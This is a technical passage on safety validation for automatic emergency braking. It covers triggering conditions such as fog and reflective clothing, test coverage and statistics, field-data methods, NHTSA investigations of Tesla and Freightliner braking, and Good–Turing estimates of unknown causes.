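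5. The car needs 21 metres to stop at 9 m/s². The remaining two metres give the system a tenth of a second to confirm the detection and build up brake pressure, which is too little, and the car hits the pedestrian.

The detector found the pedestrian, so this might count as a success in a test that scored only detection. It is a miss for the safety function because the action came too late.

Some triggering conditions make recognition fail without degrading the image. In the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, the camera system did not recognise a white trailer that resembled the bright sky behind it. Most engineers would list fog as a triggering condition, but this combination is easier to miss because a white trailer and a bright sky are each harmless on their own.

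### Checking a list against recordings

Adee and colleagues used recorded data to find what their experts had left out. They started with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and a table gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The effect they modelled was a lidar detector missing an object. Two experts supplied the initial causes, which were occlusion (another object hides it), truncation (it is partly outside the field of view) and reflections that disturb the measurement. In the network, weather influenced reflections through road and light conditions.

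The team filled in the tables from 80 per cent of the recordings. For each object in the remaining 20 per cent, it used the tables to calculate how unusual the result was. A scene needed explaining if more than 5 per cent of its objects were among the rarest 5 per cent of results. In the run that the experts examined, 62 scenes met this criterion for missed objects. The experts could not explain 29 of these. In the other 33 they noticed possible causes, most often dense traffic and the dimensions of the vehicles. In eight scenes they suspected that the annotations were wrong.

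Adee and colleagues then added some of the suggested causes to the network, one at a time, and counted the unexplained scenes again.

| Suggested cause of missed objects | Change in unexplained scenes | Experts' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −25% | Accepted |
| Highway or urban road | −4% | Undecided |
| Whether the other vehicle is parked, stopped or moving | +29% | Rejected |

The second result is undecided because the recordings contained 199,645 data points from highways and only 863 from urban roads.

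This is a better way to extend a list than asking the experts to think harder, because their ideas can be checked against the data. It still can't show that the list is complete. Adee and colleagues point out that a third factor might explain the apparent effect of traffic density. A condition that never occurs in the recordings also can't produce an unusual scene, so finding it requires other methods, which the next section covers.

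### Reflective clothing

Clothing is an obvious factor to list, but its effect is hard to predict. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, tested it at night in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). Three small SUVs from model year 2023 were driven at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. The mannequin crossed from the near or far side, under street lighting of 0, 10 or 20 lux. It wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers recognise a walking person by showing how the body moves.

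Those factors give 24 combinations with low beams. Two more sets of conditions used high beams and black clothing. Each car had up to three trials per condition, fewer if the first ones gave a clear result. The cars hit the mannequin in 59 per cent of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 per cent of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 per cent and the Subaru Forester in 2 per cent. The table gives the average loss of speed before impact with low beams.

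| Clothing | Honda CR-V | Mazda CX-5 | Subaru Forester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | None without street lighting; some at 10 and 20 lux | 30% without street lighting, 31% at 10 lux, 84% at 20 lux | 100% |
| White | Over 40% at 10 and 20 lux | About 34%, with little effect of lighting | 100% |
| Black with reflective jacket | None | 53% without street lighting, 58% at 10 lux, 62% at 20 lux | 100% |
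| Black with reflective strips | None | None | 100% in all trials but one |

The Honda and the Mazda did not slow at all for the reflective strips, at any level of lighting. The jacket helped the Mazda when there was no street lighting but made the Honda's system fail. A developer who reasoned from human eyesight would have classed reflective clothing as an easy case.

Kidd and Spivey suggest that strips on black clothing may look to the system like separate pieces instead of one human shape. They also suspect that standard test mannequins lead developers to design for a narrow range of appearances, and they recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that some manufacturers need to adjust their systems.

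Road workers wear their strips on fluorescent material, and Kidd and Spivey left open whether that would preserve the human shape. Tests by the American Automobile Association give a partial answer. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four cars from model years 2024 and 2025, again at 40 km/h, with a mannequin in either ordinary clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, the cars avoided the mannequin in these numbers of runs:

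| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The cars as a group did slightly better with high-visibility clothing, although the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five night runs with it. By day, the Accord avoided the mannequin in all ten runs, so high-visibility clothing was a problem for it only in the dark. Five runs are very few, however, and if clothing made no difference to the Accord at night, both of its successes would fall in the runs with ordinary clothing about 22 per cent of the time. The IIHS results for the other Honda make chance a less likely explanation, but neither experiment can give a miss rate for pedestrians in reflective clothing.

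### Pairs, triples and full combinations

IIHS could try every combination of direction, lighting and clothing because there were only 24. A realistic list of factors is much longer. Ten factors with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and a track running four tests an hour, day and night, would need about 30 years to test each combination once.

Testers of ordinary software often aim only to cover every pair of values from different factors. A set of tests in which each such pair occurs at least once is called a covering array. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 value pairs to cover. One test covers 45 of them, so a covering array needs at least 16 tests. Common algorithms produce one with about 30.

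The smallest useful case has three factors with two values each. Four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Clothing | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Light | Dry |
| 2 | Day | Dark | Wet |
| 3 | Dusk | Light | Wet |
| 4 | Dusk | Dark | Dry |

One test has dusk and dark clothing, another has dusk and a wet road, and a third has dark clothing and a wet road, but none of the four tests has all three conditions. If the detector fails only when a wet road reflects the fading light at dusk behind a pedestrian in dark clothing, the car passes all four tests.

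A failure can realistically depend on three values at once. The Honda CR-V did not slow when the clothing was black, the headlamps were on low beam and there was no street lighting, but it did slow if either the headlamps or the street lighting improved. A pairwise test plan could cover every pair of these values without ever testing all three together.

Covering triples takes more tests. The ten factors have 7,680 value triples, and each test covers 120, so the array needs at least 64 tests. An array of 30 tests can cover at most 3,600 triples, which leaves more than half untested.

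Software testers accept tests that cover only pairs of settings because many programming faults appear as soon as one or two settings have particular values. There is no similar reason to expect this of a trained detector, whose output depends on all the pixels together. A covering array also provides very little evidence about each combination. Many pairs occur in only one or two tests, and a single pass is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95 per cent. The array works well as a first search that needs few tests to find failures that happen every time, such as the response to reflective strips, but it doesn't support a claim about a failure rate.

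### Coverage of the ODD and of the network

ODD coverage measures how fully the tests cover the conditions in which the manufacturer says the function works. The simplest version counts conditions, so if an ODD has 20 conditions and the tests include 15, coverage is 75 per cent. Weighting by exposure can give a different figure. If the five missing conditions make up 0.5 per cent of driving, the same tests cover 99.5 per cent of it. A safety case needs both figures, because a manufacturer could otherwise quote only the one that looks better.

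Neither figure depends on how much evidence there is about a condition. Adee and colleagues' recordings count as covering urban roads because they include 863 data points from them, but the experts needed more data to decide whether urban driving mattered. It would be more useful to count a condition as covered only after a minimum number of independent demands, and to report the misses alongside.

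The ODD also describes only the surroundings. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) argue in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* that it does not specify what the vehicle must be able to do there. They combine a six-layer description of the surroundings, from road geometry to weather and digital information, with 21 driving behaviours such as emergency braking and changing lanes. Each combination produces a set of test scenarios. Tests of pedestrian braking can similarly combine each condition with each kind of situation the system must brake for, because a detector that finds a standing adult in rain may miss a child who steps out between parked cars in the same rain. Combining 20 conditions with the six pedestrian movements in the US standard gives 120 combinations to cover.

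Testers can instead measure coverage inside the model. Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017) as the share of a network's neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test has run may contain an undiscovered fault. The analogy is poor because a neuron usually has no separate function that a test could check. A pedestrian at dusk may activate the same neurons as a pedestrian at noon but in a different pattern, and the detector may recognise only one of them.

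Experiments also cast doubt on neuron coverage as a test measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues altered inputs to increase neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage revealed fewer defects, looked less natural and favoured certain outputs. High neuron coverage may be harmless in a set of ordinary recordings, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the function handles a triggering condition.

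### How an average hides a condition

Suppose a function misses 50 per cent of demands in one condition, which accounts for 1 per cent of all demands, and 0.1 per cent of the rest. Its average miss rate is

0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.6%

This meets a limit of 1 per cent, even though the condition causes five out of six misses. A random sample might not reveal the problem either. About 5 per cent of samples of 299 demands would not include the condition, and the function would have a 17 per cent chance of completing 299 demands without a miss.

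Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research in which automatic braking for pedestrians reduced the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent. The benefit did not appear at night on unlit roads, where the risk of death is highest.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, calculate total risk by multiplying the risk in each subgroup of conditions by that subgroup's probability and adding the results. They say that small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the total. Their formula suggests the opposite, because a rare subgroup's low probability keeps its contribution small. A limit on total risk therefore does little to protect people in a rare subgroup, so each important condition needs its own limit.

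Weighting also prevents overestimates of the miss rate, since a good test programme deliberately includes a larger share of difficult cases than occurs on the road. If a team stages 1,000 demands in fog with 100 misses and 1,000 in clear air with two, the combined miss rate is 5.1 per cent. If fog accounts for 1 per cent of demands on the road, the expected miss rate there is 0.3 per cent. The weights have to be shares of demands, which may differ from shares of driving. They are also estimates. If the share of fog could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3 per cent, the expected miss rate ranges from about 0.25 to 0.5 per cent.

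### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, built these ideas into a method for field data. It divides the ODD into situations, such as "rainy and night", and keeps a separate count of successes and failures in each. With r successes and s failures, and no earlier knowledge, the estimated success rate is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

and the uncertainty is 2 / (r + s + 2), which starts at 1 and falls as evidence accumulates. An overall estimate then weights each situation by how often it occurs and carries the uncertainty of both the success rates and the weights.

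Herd and colleagues applied it to a YOLOv12 detector on 10,000 road images from the public BDD100K dataset. Their success rate is recall, the share of annotated people the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
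| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 would not indicate a problem with fog at dawn or dusk. The weighted overall estimate is also 0.653 because the weights came from the same images, but its uncertainty is about 21 times as large.

Moustafa and colleagues distinguish a data gap, where there is too little evidence to judge, from a confirmed performance gap. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk mainly as a data gap and suggest restricting use in those conditions or collecting more data first. However, the 22 observations may already point to a performance gap. If they were independent, recall in this situation would lie between roughly 0.10 and 0.44 with 95 per cent probability, well below the pooled figure. But several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, which would make the evidence weaker than 22 independent observations.

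Results for sparse situations are also sensitive to wrong labels. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-daytime results into the foggy situation to imitate a faulty weather label, and even small amounts had a visible effect. Based on the counts in the table, the estimated recall in fog would double to about 0.51 if 1 per cent of the clear-daytime observations were wrongly labelled as foggy. Herd and colleagues conclude that realistic labelling errors do not change the ranking of the situations. This is true in this example, but setting a limit for the foggy situation would need far more reliable labels than ranking does.

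As with any other method, each new factor multiplies the number of situations, and most of them soon contain little data. In the test images, a truck on a foggy night appeared exactly once, and the detector missed it. The estimate there is 0.33, which comes mostly from the formula's starting value. Situations defined more broadly contain more data but can again hide a weakness. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing at night as a possible example. They also acknowledge that the overall estimate can't include conditions that nobody has defined.

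### A coverage plan for 20 conditions

Suppose a team has a list of 20 conditions and wants a miss rate of at most 1 per cent in each. The formula for tests without a failure gives 299 independent demands without a miss for each condition, or 5,980 in total.

That is enough if the team releases the function only when all 20 conditions pass, because a condition above the limit would then have at most a 5 per cent chance of going undetected. It is not enough if the team judges each condition separately and admits to the ODD only those that pass. If all 20 were just above the limit, the chance that at least one would pass by luck would be 64 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all the admitted conditions at once, the team can divide the 5 per cent risk by 20. Each condition then needs 597 clean demands, for a total of 11,940.

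Either plan is difficult for even a good function to pass. A function that misses only 0.1 per cent of demands in every condition, a tenth of the limit, would complete all 5,980 demands without a miss only about once in 400 attempts. Allowing two misses per condition raises the requirement to 628 demands per condition, or 12,560 in total, and gives the same function a 59 per cent chance of passing in every condition.

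The team could reduce the number of clean demands needed by accepting a weaker limit in rare conditions. If five common conditions keep the 1 per cent limit and 15 rare ones get 10 per cent, the plan for release on all 20 needs 1,930 clean demands. If each rare condition accounts for 0.1 per cent of demands, together they would add at most 0.15 percentage points to the overall miss rate. However, people who meet the car in those conditions may face ten times the risk of everyone else, so this choice belongs in the safety case.

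Ordinary driving can't supply enough demands. If a car meets one demand per 500,000 km and a condition is present in 0.1 per cent of driving, independently of the demand, the two coincide on average once in 500 million km. Collecting 299 such demands takes about 150 billion km. A million cars, each driving 15,000 km a year, would need ten years to cover that distance.

Staged tests are much faster. At four an hour, 5,980 runs take about 1,500 hours, or 187 eight-hour working days. Making the runs independent is difficult because the team has to vary the pedestrian, the clothing, the background and the density of the fog. It also has to wait for natural fog unless it can create fog artificially.

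### When a condition is too expensive to cover

One response is to remove the condition from the ODD. This suits a system that drives the car, because it can hand over to the driver or refuse to start. It is less useful for an emergency brake, because the driver will still drive in fog, and a brake that switches itself off there will miss every pedestrian instead of half of them. If the brake stays on, excluding fog from the ODD mainly corrects the manufacturer's claim about where it works. Switching it off in fog makes sense only if its false activations there do more harm than its correct activations prevent.

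Adding another type of sensor can remove the weakness itself, provided that the condition doesn't disturb both sensors. Knowing how the condition leads to a miss helps in choosing the sensor. Fog reduces the range of a lidar as well as the contrast of a camera image, so a lidar is a poor remedy for fog, but it should cope well with darkness because it supplies its own light. A second sensor doesn't guarantee a response, however. Two of the three cars in the IIHS tests had radar as well as cameras, and two of the three didn't brake in the tests with reflective strips, so at least one car with radar failed to brake.

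The car can also try to recognise the condition and respond safely. In the fog example, a car travelling at 40 km/h would need only 7 metres to stop. Since the detector finds the pedestrian at 23 metres, the car would have about 1.5 seconds to spare instead of a tenth of a second. An automated car can slow down by itself, while a car with only emergency braking can warn the driver. On unlit roads, switching to high beams may help. In the IIHS tests with black clothing, high beams increased the average speed reduction from zero to 40 per cent for the Honda and from 30 to 68 per cent for the Mazda, though neither reduction is enough to avoid the pedestrian.

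Testing whether the car recognises fog requires no pedestrians, so it takes far less effort than testing the brake in fog. Suppose the detector misses half of the demands in fog, and the safe response prevents all of these misses when the car recognises the fog. To reduce the miss rate in fog to 1 per cent, the car may fail to recognise at most 2 per cent of foggy stretches, and 149 stretches without an error would support that. If fog is present in 0.1 per cent of driving and a foggy stretch is 20 km long, the fleet encounters one every 20,000 km and must drive about 3 million km to encounter 149. Staged runs at the lower speed are still needed to show that the response works.

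The 2 per cent figure assumes that the detector does no worse in fog that the car overlooks than in other fog. If the same images confuse both the fog recognition and the pedestrian detector, the detector could miss nearly every pedestrian in unrecognised fog. The car must then overlook no more than 1 per cent of foggy stretches, and supporting that figure takes 299 such stretches and about 6 million km of driving.

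## Finding the conditions that nobody listed

No team can list every triggering condition through analysis alone. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) starts from an extensive list drawn from standards and research, but concludes that the real world contains infinitely many conditions, too many to cover by hand. Teams discover the missing ones when cars encounter them on the road, provided that someone notices and records them.

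### What road use reveals

The most direct evidence is a recording of each activation. The car holds the last few seconds of sensor data in memory and saves them when the function brakes, so engineers can look for the cause. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to the manufacturer of Freightliner trucks, suggests what else a useful record contains. For each incident, the agency asks for the location, the type of road, and features such as overpasses and construction plates. It also asks for the speed before and after, how long and how hard the truck braked, and which of its systems commanded the braking.

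A manufacturer can also run new software in the background while a person drives. The software receives live sensor data and decides when it would brake, but it has no connection to the brakes. A wrong decision harms nobody, so the team can try an early version or a very low decision threshold and collect many more events. The team can then compare the software's decisions with the driver's behaviour. If the software would have braked hard but the driver kept a steady speed and hit nothing, the software was probably wrong. If the driver braked hard and the software would not have, it may have missed a demand.

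Software in the car can make a similar comparison by itself. In an interview for *Using validator design and SoTIF processes to address the million miles problem* (James, 2023), Andrew Backhouse of Zenseact, which develops driver-assistance software, describes "validators" that check earlier outputs against later information. If the car brakes for an object and a closer view shows that nothing is there, the car can stop braking and mark the scene for analysis.

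Complaints are the easiest source to use, and they can reveal conditions that the official tests leave out. Trucking Dive reported that some Freightliner drivers who complained about sudden braking mentioned bridges and overhead signs, neither of which is on the US test track for cars.

### Why misses stay hidden

These sources all reveal false activations more easily than misses. When the function brakes for no reason, it startles the driver and triggers a recording. A miss leaves no trace in a system that records only activations. If the driver brakes in time, nobody may learn that the function would not have activated. If the driver doesn't, the police will probably attribute the crash to inattention.

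In the earlier fleet example, the middle threshold produced 1,000 false activations and 20 misses in 100 million km. Recording every activation captures all 1,000 false activations and none of the misses. Suppose drivers brake just in time in 18 of the 20 misses. To find those 18, the cars would also have to save a recording whenever a driver brakes hard. If that happens once every 1,000 km, the team receives 100,000 recordings, nearly all of ordinary hard braking.

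A second detector, such as a larger network that is too slow to use in the car, could help search the recordings for pedestrians that the car's own detector missed. It will find few of them if it was trained on the same images and has the same weaknesses.

### Deciding whether an activation was false

On a test track, the tester knows in advance whether the car should brake, but on the road, the absence of a crash could mean either that the braking was unnecessary or that it worked. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) found several definitions of necessary braking in the literature: a driver would want it, the situation is dangerous by some measure, or a collision would otherwise have happened. If a car is about to pass a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare, braking could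 be justified under the first two definitions but would be false under the last.

Manufacturers often leave the decision to human labellers who watch the recordings. Their judgements vary with experience and with how much of the situation they can see. They may also not know which object the system reacted to. A labeller could then approve braking for an object that did not exist, because the street looked dangerous for another reason.

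Betschinske and Peters instead propose a rule based on what they call the Prediction Divergence Principle. An emergency braking function activates because it predicts a collision, so the activation was correct if the prediction was correct. They check the prediction by comparing it with what the sensors recorded afterwards. This is difficult because braking, by the driver or the function, changes what happens next.

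The rule therefore replaces the car's recorded motion with a hypothetical one. The hypothetical car follows the recorded path but keeps the acceleration it had at the moment of the prediction, as if the driver had noticed nothing. The other road user moves as recorded. Let d_h(t) be the distance between the outlines of the hypothetical car and the other road user at time t, and d_r(t) the distance in the actual recording. Over the period of the prediction, it counts as true if

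min d_h(t) = 0 and min d_r(t) > 0

and as false in every other case.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb 20 metres ahead, and the driver stops in time. The hypothetical car continues at the same speed and covers the 20 metres in 1.4 seconds. The prediction was true if the recorded pedestrian is in its path at that moment, and false if the pedestrian has stepped back onto the pavement by then.

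The condition on d_r deals with bad data. If the recorded outlines overlap but nobody reported a crash, one of the positions must be wrong, and the rule counts the prediction as false. Betschinske and Peters accept that this may count a justified activation as false, because they never want to count a dangerous false activation as justified.

They tried the rule on a deliberately simple braking system. It detects every road user within 200 metres in a 60-degree field of view and extrapolates their movements for five seconds. If it predicts a collision for more than 0.3 seconds, it brakes partially when the time to collision is below 1.6 seconds and fully when it is below 0.6 seconds. These thresholds come from a 2009 commercial system. The input was 58,564 km of driving filmed by drones, so the system could only register when it would have braked.

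The system would have braked 358 times. Betschinske and Peters set aside 108 events in which a road user left the drone's view too early and 46 with possible errors in the data. Of the remaining 204, the rule classified 36 as true and 168 as false. Before the 46 were removed, 169 of the 250 events came from intersections, which made up about 1 per cent of the distance, and none came from the 35,961 km of ordinary motorway driving. The system's rate of false activations per kilometre would therefore depend almost entirely on how many junctions the route contained.

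Three people with a background in automotive engineering judged the same events. In 73 per cent of cases, all three agreed on whether the activation was justified. On average, their ratings were closer to the rule's classification than to one another's, but most of the events were plainly false, which makes this result less impressive. In 21 of the 36 events that the rule classified as true, at least one labeller was unsure or disagreed. In 18 of those, the car was still accelerating or had only begun to brake lightly, and a very small change would have prevented the collision. A driver slowing gently for a junction can look about to crash, because the hypothetical car never brakes any harder.

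The rule also assumes that other people would have moved the same way if the car had not slowed down. At a crossing, a pedestrian often walks on because the driver is braking. The hypothetical car then hits a pedestrian who would in reality have waited, and an unnecessary activation counts as justified, which is the kind of error the rule is supposed to exclude.

A more important limit for finding triggering conditions is that the simple system took its data from the drone recordings and had no sensors of its own, so it could not mistake a shadow for a car. In a real car, the sensors that made the mistake also supply the record used to check it. If the car drives through a false object, the outlines overlap and the rule correctly classifies the prediction as false. But if the function stops the car short of the false object and the sensors keep detecting the object, the rule wrongly classifies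 the prediction as true. Running the function silently mostly avoids this, since the driver has no reason to stop.

Betschinske and Peters advise against replacing human labellers with the rule in its current form. They suggest using it to sort events before labelling and to check the labellers' consistency. The rule would not help find misses, because it starts from a predicted collision.

### Complaints about Tesla cars and Freightliner trucks

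NHTSA's investigation of unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y shows that complaints can reveal a lot about a problem but are a poor measure of how often it occurs. The investigation concerned adaptive cruise control and the driver-assistance features built on it, not emergency braking. The cars braked unexpectedly only while these features were in use, and without the warnings that accompany an emergency stop.

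NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), which opened the investigation on 16 February 2022, lists 354 complaints. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), gives 314 for the same date. By 4 May, complaints had reached 758, according to a letter to Tesla from NHTSA (2022). The closing document notes that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. More owners had learned that they could complain, and it is unlikely that the cars braked twice as often in May as in February.

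By the end, NHTSA had 1,182 reports from owners and Tesla had 25,731, nearly 22 times as many. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which points to a triggering condition. Some of Tesla's data was also consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. A change of sensors can evidently expose conditions that did not matter before, although the closing document doesn't establish that this change caused the braking.

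On 29 June 2026, NHTSA closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 cars. The agency had found no crashes, and incidents had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. Mint (2026), following Reuters, reported that NHTSA believed software updates from early 2022 had worked. In its closing document, however, NHTSA reports the updates and the decline without saying that the updates caused it, and adds that closing the investigation is not a finding that no defect exists.

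The Freightliner inquiry does concern emergency braking, and the consequences have been worse. It began in May 2023 with 18 complaints about a population of some 250,000 trucks. In NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2023), drivers describe anything from brief braking to a full stop in the lane. When the agency's laboratory tested one of the trucks, it braked hard as it approached a steel trench plate. Daimler Truck North America, the manufacturer, replied that the plate did not represent real driving. Whether the company is right depends on how often trucks meet such plates and brake, and in its 2026 letter the agency asks for the road features at each incident.

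By October 2025, NHTSA had 347 separate reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis (NHTSA, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the vehicle by about 5 mph.

NHTSA also compared the braking systems in these trucks. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance failed at similar rates, while trucks of the same models and years with a different system, OnGuard, had far fewer claims. This is better evidence than a count of complaints, because bridges and overhead signs are the same for both systems. It isn't conclusive, since fleets that chose OnGuard may use different routes or report less.

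Neither case provides a failure rate. Assuming each of the 250,000 trucks drove 100,000 km a year for five years, the 347 reports amount to one per 360 million km. Most drivers who lose 5 mph for a moment presumably never report it, so the true rate could be far higher.

### A software fault at Paccar

In November 2026, the manufacturer Paccar recalled more than 6,000 Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks because their radar could treat stationary or slow objects in the left lane as relevant vehicles, causing the trucks to brake. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* attributes the problem to software that did not save its settings correctly and went back to a default that placed the radar farther left than it really was. Paccar had received eight warranty claims and eight reports, with no injuries, and estimated that 0.1 per cent of the trucks had the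 problem. That would be about six trucks, too few to account for eight claims unless some trucks produced more than one.

To a driver, this is the same event as braking for a shadow, but an engineer sees a difference because the truck was not working as specified. A dealer can check each truck for the wrong setting, and correcting it restores the intended behaviour. If a truck that is working as specified brakes for the shadow of a bridge, the weakness is a functional insufficiency, and removing it means changing the detector, the threshold or the specification.

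The pattern of events usually shows whether the cause is a fault or an insufficiency. A fault makes one truck brake in many places where identical trucks pass without trouble, while an insufficiency makes many trucks brake under the same condition, such as at one bridge when the sun is low. Some cases are mixed. For example, a radar that is slightly misaligned, but within its permitted tolerance, may cause trouble only near overhead signs. In its letter to Daimler, NHTSA asks about both the limits for detecting misalignment and any SOTIF analysis.

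Faults can also cause misses, and these are easier to discover than misses from an insufficiency. The Brake Report's *Autocar recalls 2025 2026 Xpeditor trucks for AEB fault* describes 239 trucks in which a software error switched off emergency braking during turns, and a warning lamp lit up each time.

### How likely the next cause is to be new

Suppose a team investigates 400 false activations, removes those that came from faults, replaces them with others until it has 400 again, and assigns each to a triggering condition. Some conditions appear dozens of times, but 36 appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses that number to estimate how likely the next event is to have a cause that is not on the list:

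P(new cause) ≈ n₁ / n = 36 / 400 = 9%

where n is the number of events and n₁ the number of causes seen exactly once.

The reasoning is simple. Take any one of the 400 events and imagine that it happened last. Its cause would have been new at that point only if none of the other 399 events shared it, and that is true of exactly 36 events. In symbols, if cause i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of n₁/n is

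Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

which is the probability that an event has a cause absent from n − 1 others.

The estimate's margin of error depends partly on how many causes appeared twice. If 15 did, a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 13 per cent.

The 9 per cent is a share of false activations, so estimating the risk also requires their rate per kilometre. If the function brakes falsely once per 100,000 km, a false activation from a cause not on the team's list happens about once per 1.1 million km. That rate would remain if the team fixed every listed cause and introduced no others. The estimate doesn't show whether these activations come from a few causes or thousands.

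*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from conditions never seen to conditions seen too rarely to support a claim. The ordinary Good–Turing formulas allow a simple version of this. The chance that the next event has a cause seen exactly once is about 2n₂/n, where n₂ is the number of causes seen twice. With n₂ = 15, that is 7.5 per cent. Adding the chance of a cause never seen, about one event in six will have a cause the team has seen at most once.

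The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide the causes. If they split ten of the causes seen twice into pairs such as "bridge shadow, morning" and "bridge shadow, evening", each seen once, n₁ rises from 36 to 56 and the estimate rises from 9 to 14 per cent. The engineers should set their categories before they count, and a useful category is one that a single repair would remove.

The events must also be independent. Suppose 12 of the causes appear three times each, in each case because a single commuter passed the same bridge on three mornings. Counting each commuter's three passes as one event leaves 376 events and 48 causes seen once, and the estimate becomes 13 per cent.

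Finally, the next event has to come from the same conditions as the first 400. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, writes that inference from past operation assumes that neither the system nor its use has changed. If none of the 400 events happened in winter, and winter will produce a quarter of next year's events, the estimate covers only the other three-quarters. The overall chance of a new cause is then between 7 per cent, if winter brings nothing new, and 32 per cent, if every winter event has a new cause. A new region raises the same problem because it brings unfamiliar signs, vehicles and road surfaces.

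A new software version is a harder case, because causes of false activations that appeared 50 times may vanish and new ones may appear on the same streets. The team can repeat the count using stored recordings, but only if these include ordinary driving, because a collection of the old version's false activations contains few of the scenes that would mislead only the new one.

The estimate also covers only the events the team investigates, so a count of false activations gives no information about unknown causes of misses.

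### Koopman's heavy tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, has argued since 2018 that fixing failures as they appear may never make these vehicles safe enough. Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary vehicles. Each meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average, or about 1,000 times in its billion miles of testing.

| | Few causes | Many rare causes |
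|---|---|---|
| Number of different surprises | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Seen during testing | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| After fixing everything seen | With luck, no surprises left | One per 1.01 million miles |

In the second column, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand repairs improve the vehicle by 1 per cent. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because the many rare causes together account for most of the total. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach safety simply by driving, failing and fixing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies this to the SOTIF process, where a developer may find it too expensive to discover enough unknown hazardous scenarios, even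 if every known one is under control.

A Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two vehicles. With 100 causes seen about ten times each, hardly any appear exactly once, and the estimate is close to zero. With 100,000 causes, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises have a cause seen only once, and the estimate is 99 per cent. The 9 per cent in the earlier example is much closer to the first case, so fixing the known causes there would remove about nine false activations in ten. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". A team can begin to answer that question for its own function by sorting its events by cause.

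Koopman's arithmetic also assumes that each repair removes one cause. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum discussion, supports this assumption by arguing that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one does not fix the rest. That is often true when the repair is a written rule. But a detector trained on a thousand strange scenes may get better at strange scenes it has not seen, or it may learn only those thousand. The team can find out which happens by retraining the detector on causes discovered before a certain date and testing it on those discovered later.

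### Limiting exposure and severity

A manufacturer doesn't need to know the remaining causes if it can show that together they do little harm. Suppose the function brakes falsely once per million km and 9 per cent of these events have a new cause, which is one per 11 million km. If a quarter of those end in a rear-end collision, as in the earlier invented example, new causes lead to one collision per 44 million km. That would be well within the example's target of one per 6 million km, however many causes there are.

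Severity limits are useful here because they apply even to causes nobody has thought of. A function that can reduce speed by at most 50 km/h will keep to that limit whatever shadow or sign triggers it. One participant in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* similarly argues that an insurance company's tail must end somewhere because its largest possible payout is finite. The argument is weaker for misses, because no setting limits the speed at which the car hits a pedestrian the function never detected.

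The exposure half of the argument needs good data on how often conditions occur. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), traffic statistics, weather records and similar sources probably cannot supply this data in their present form, and triggering conditions depend on one another. The assumed quarter may also be too low for new causes, if those causes tend to occur in dense traffic.

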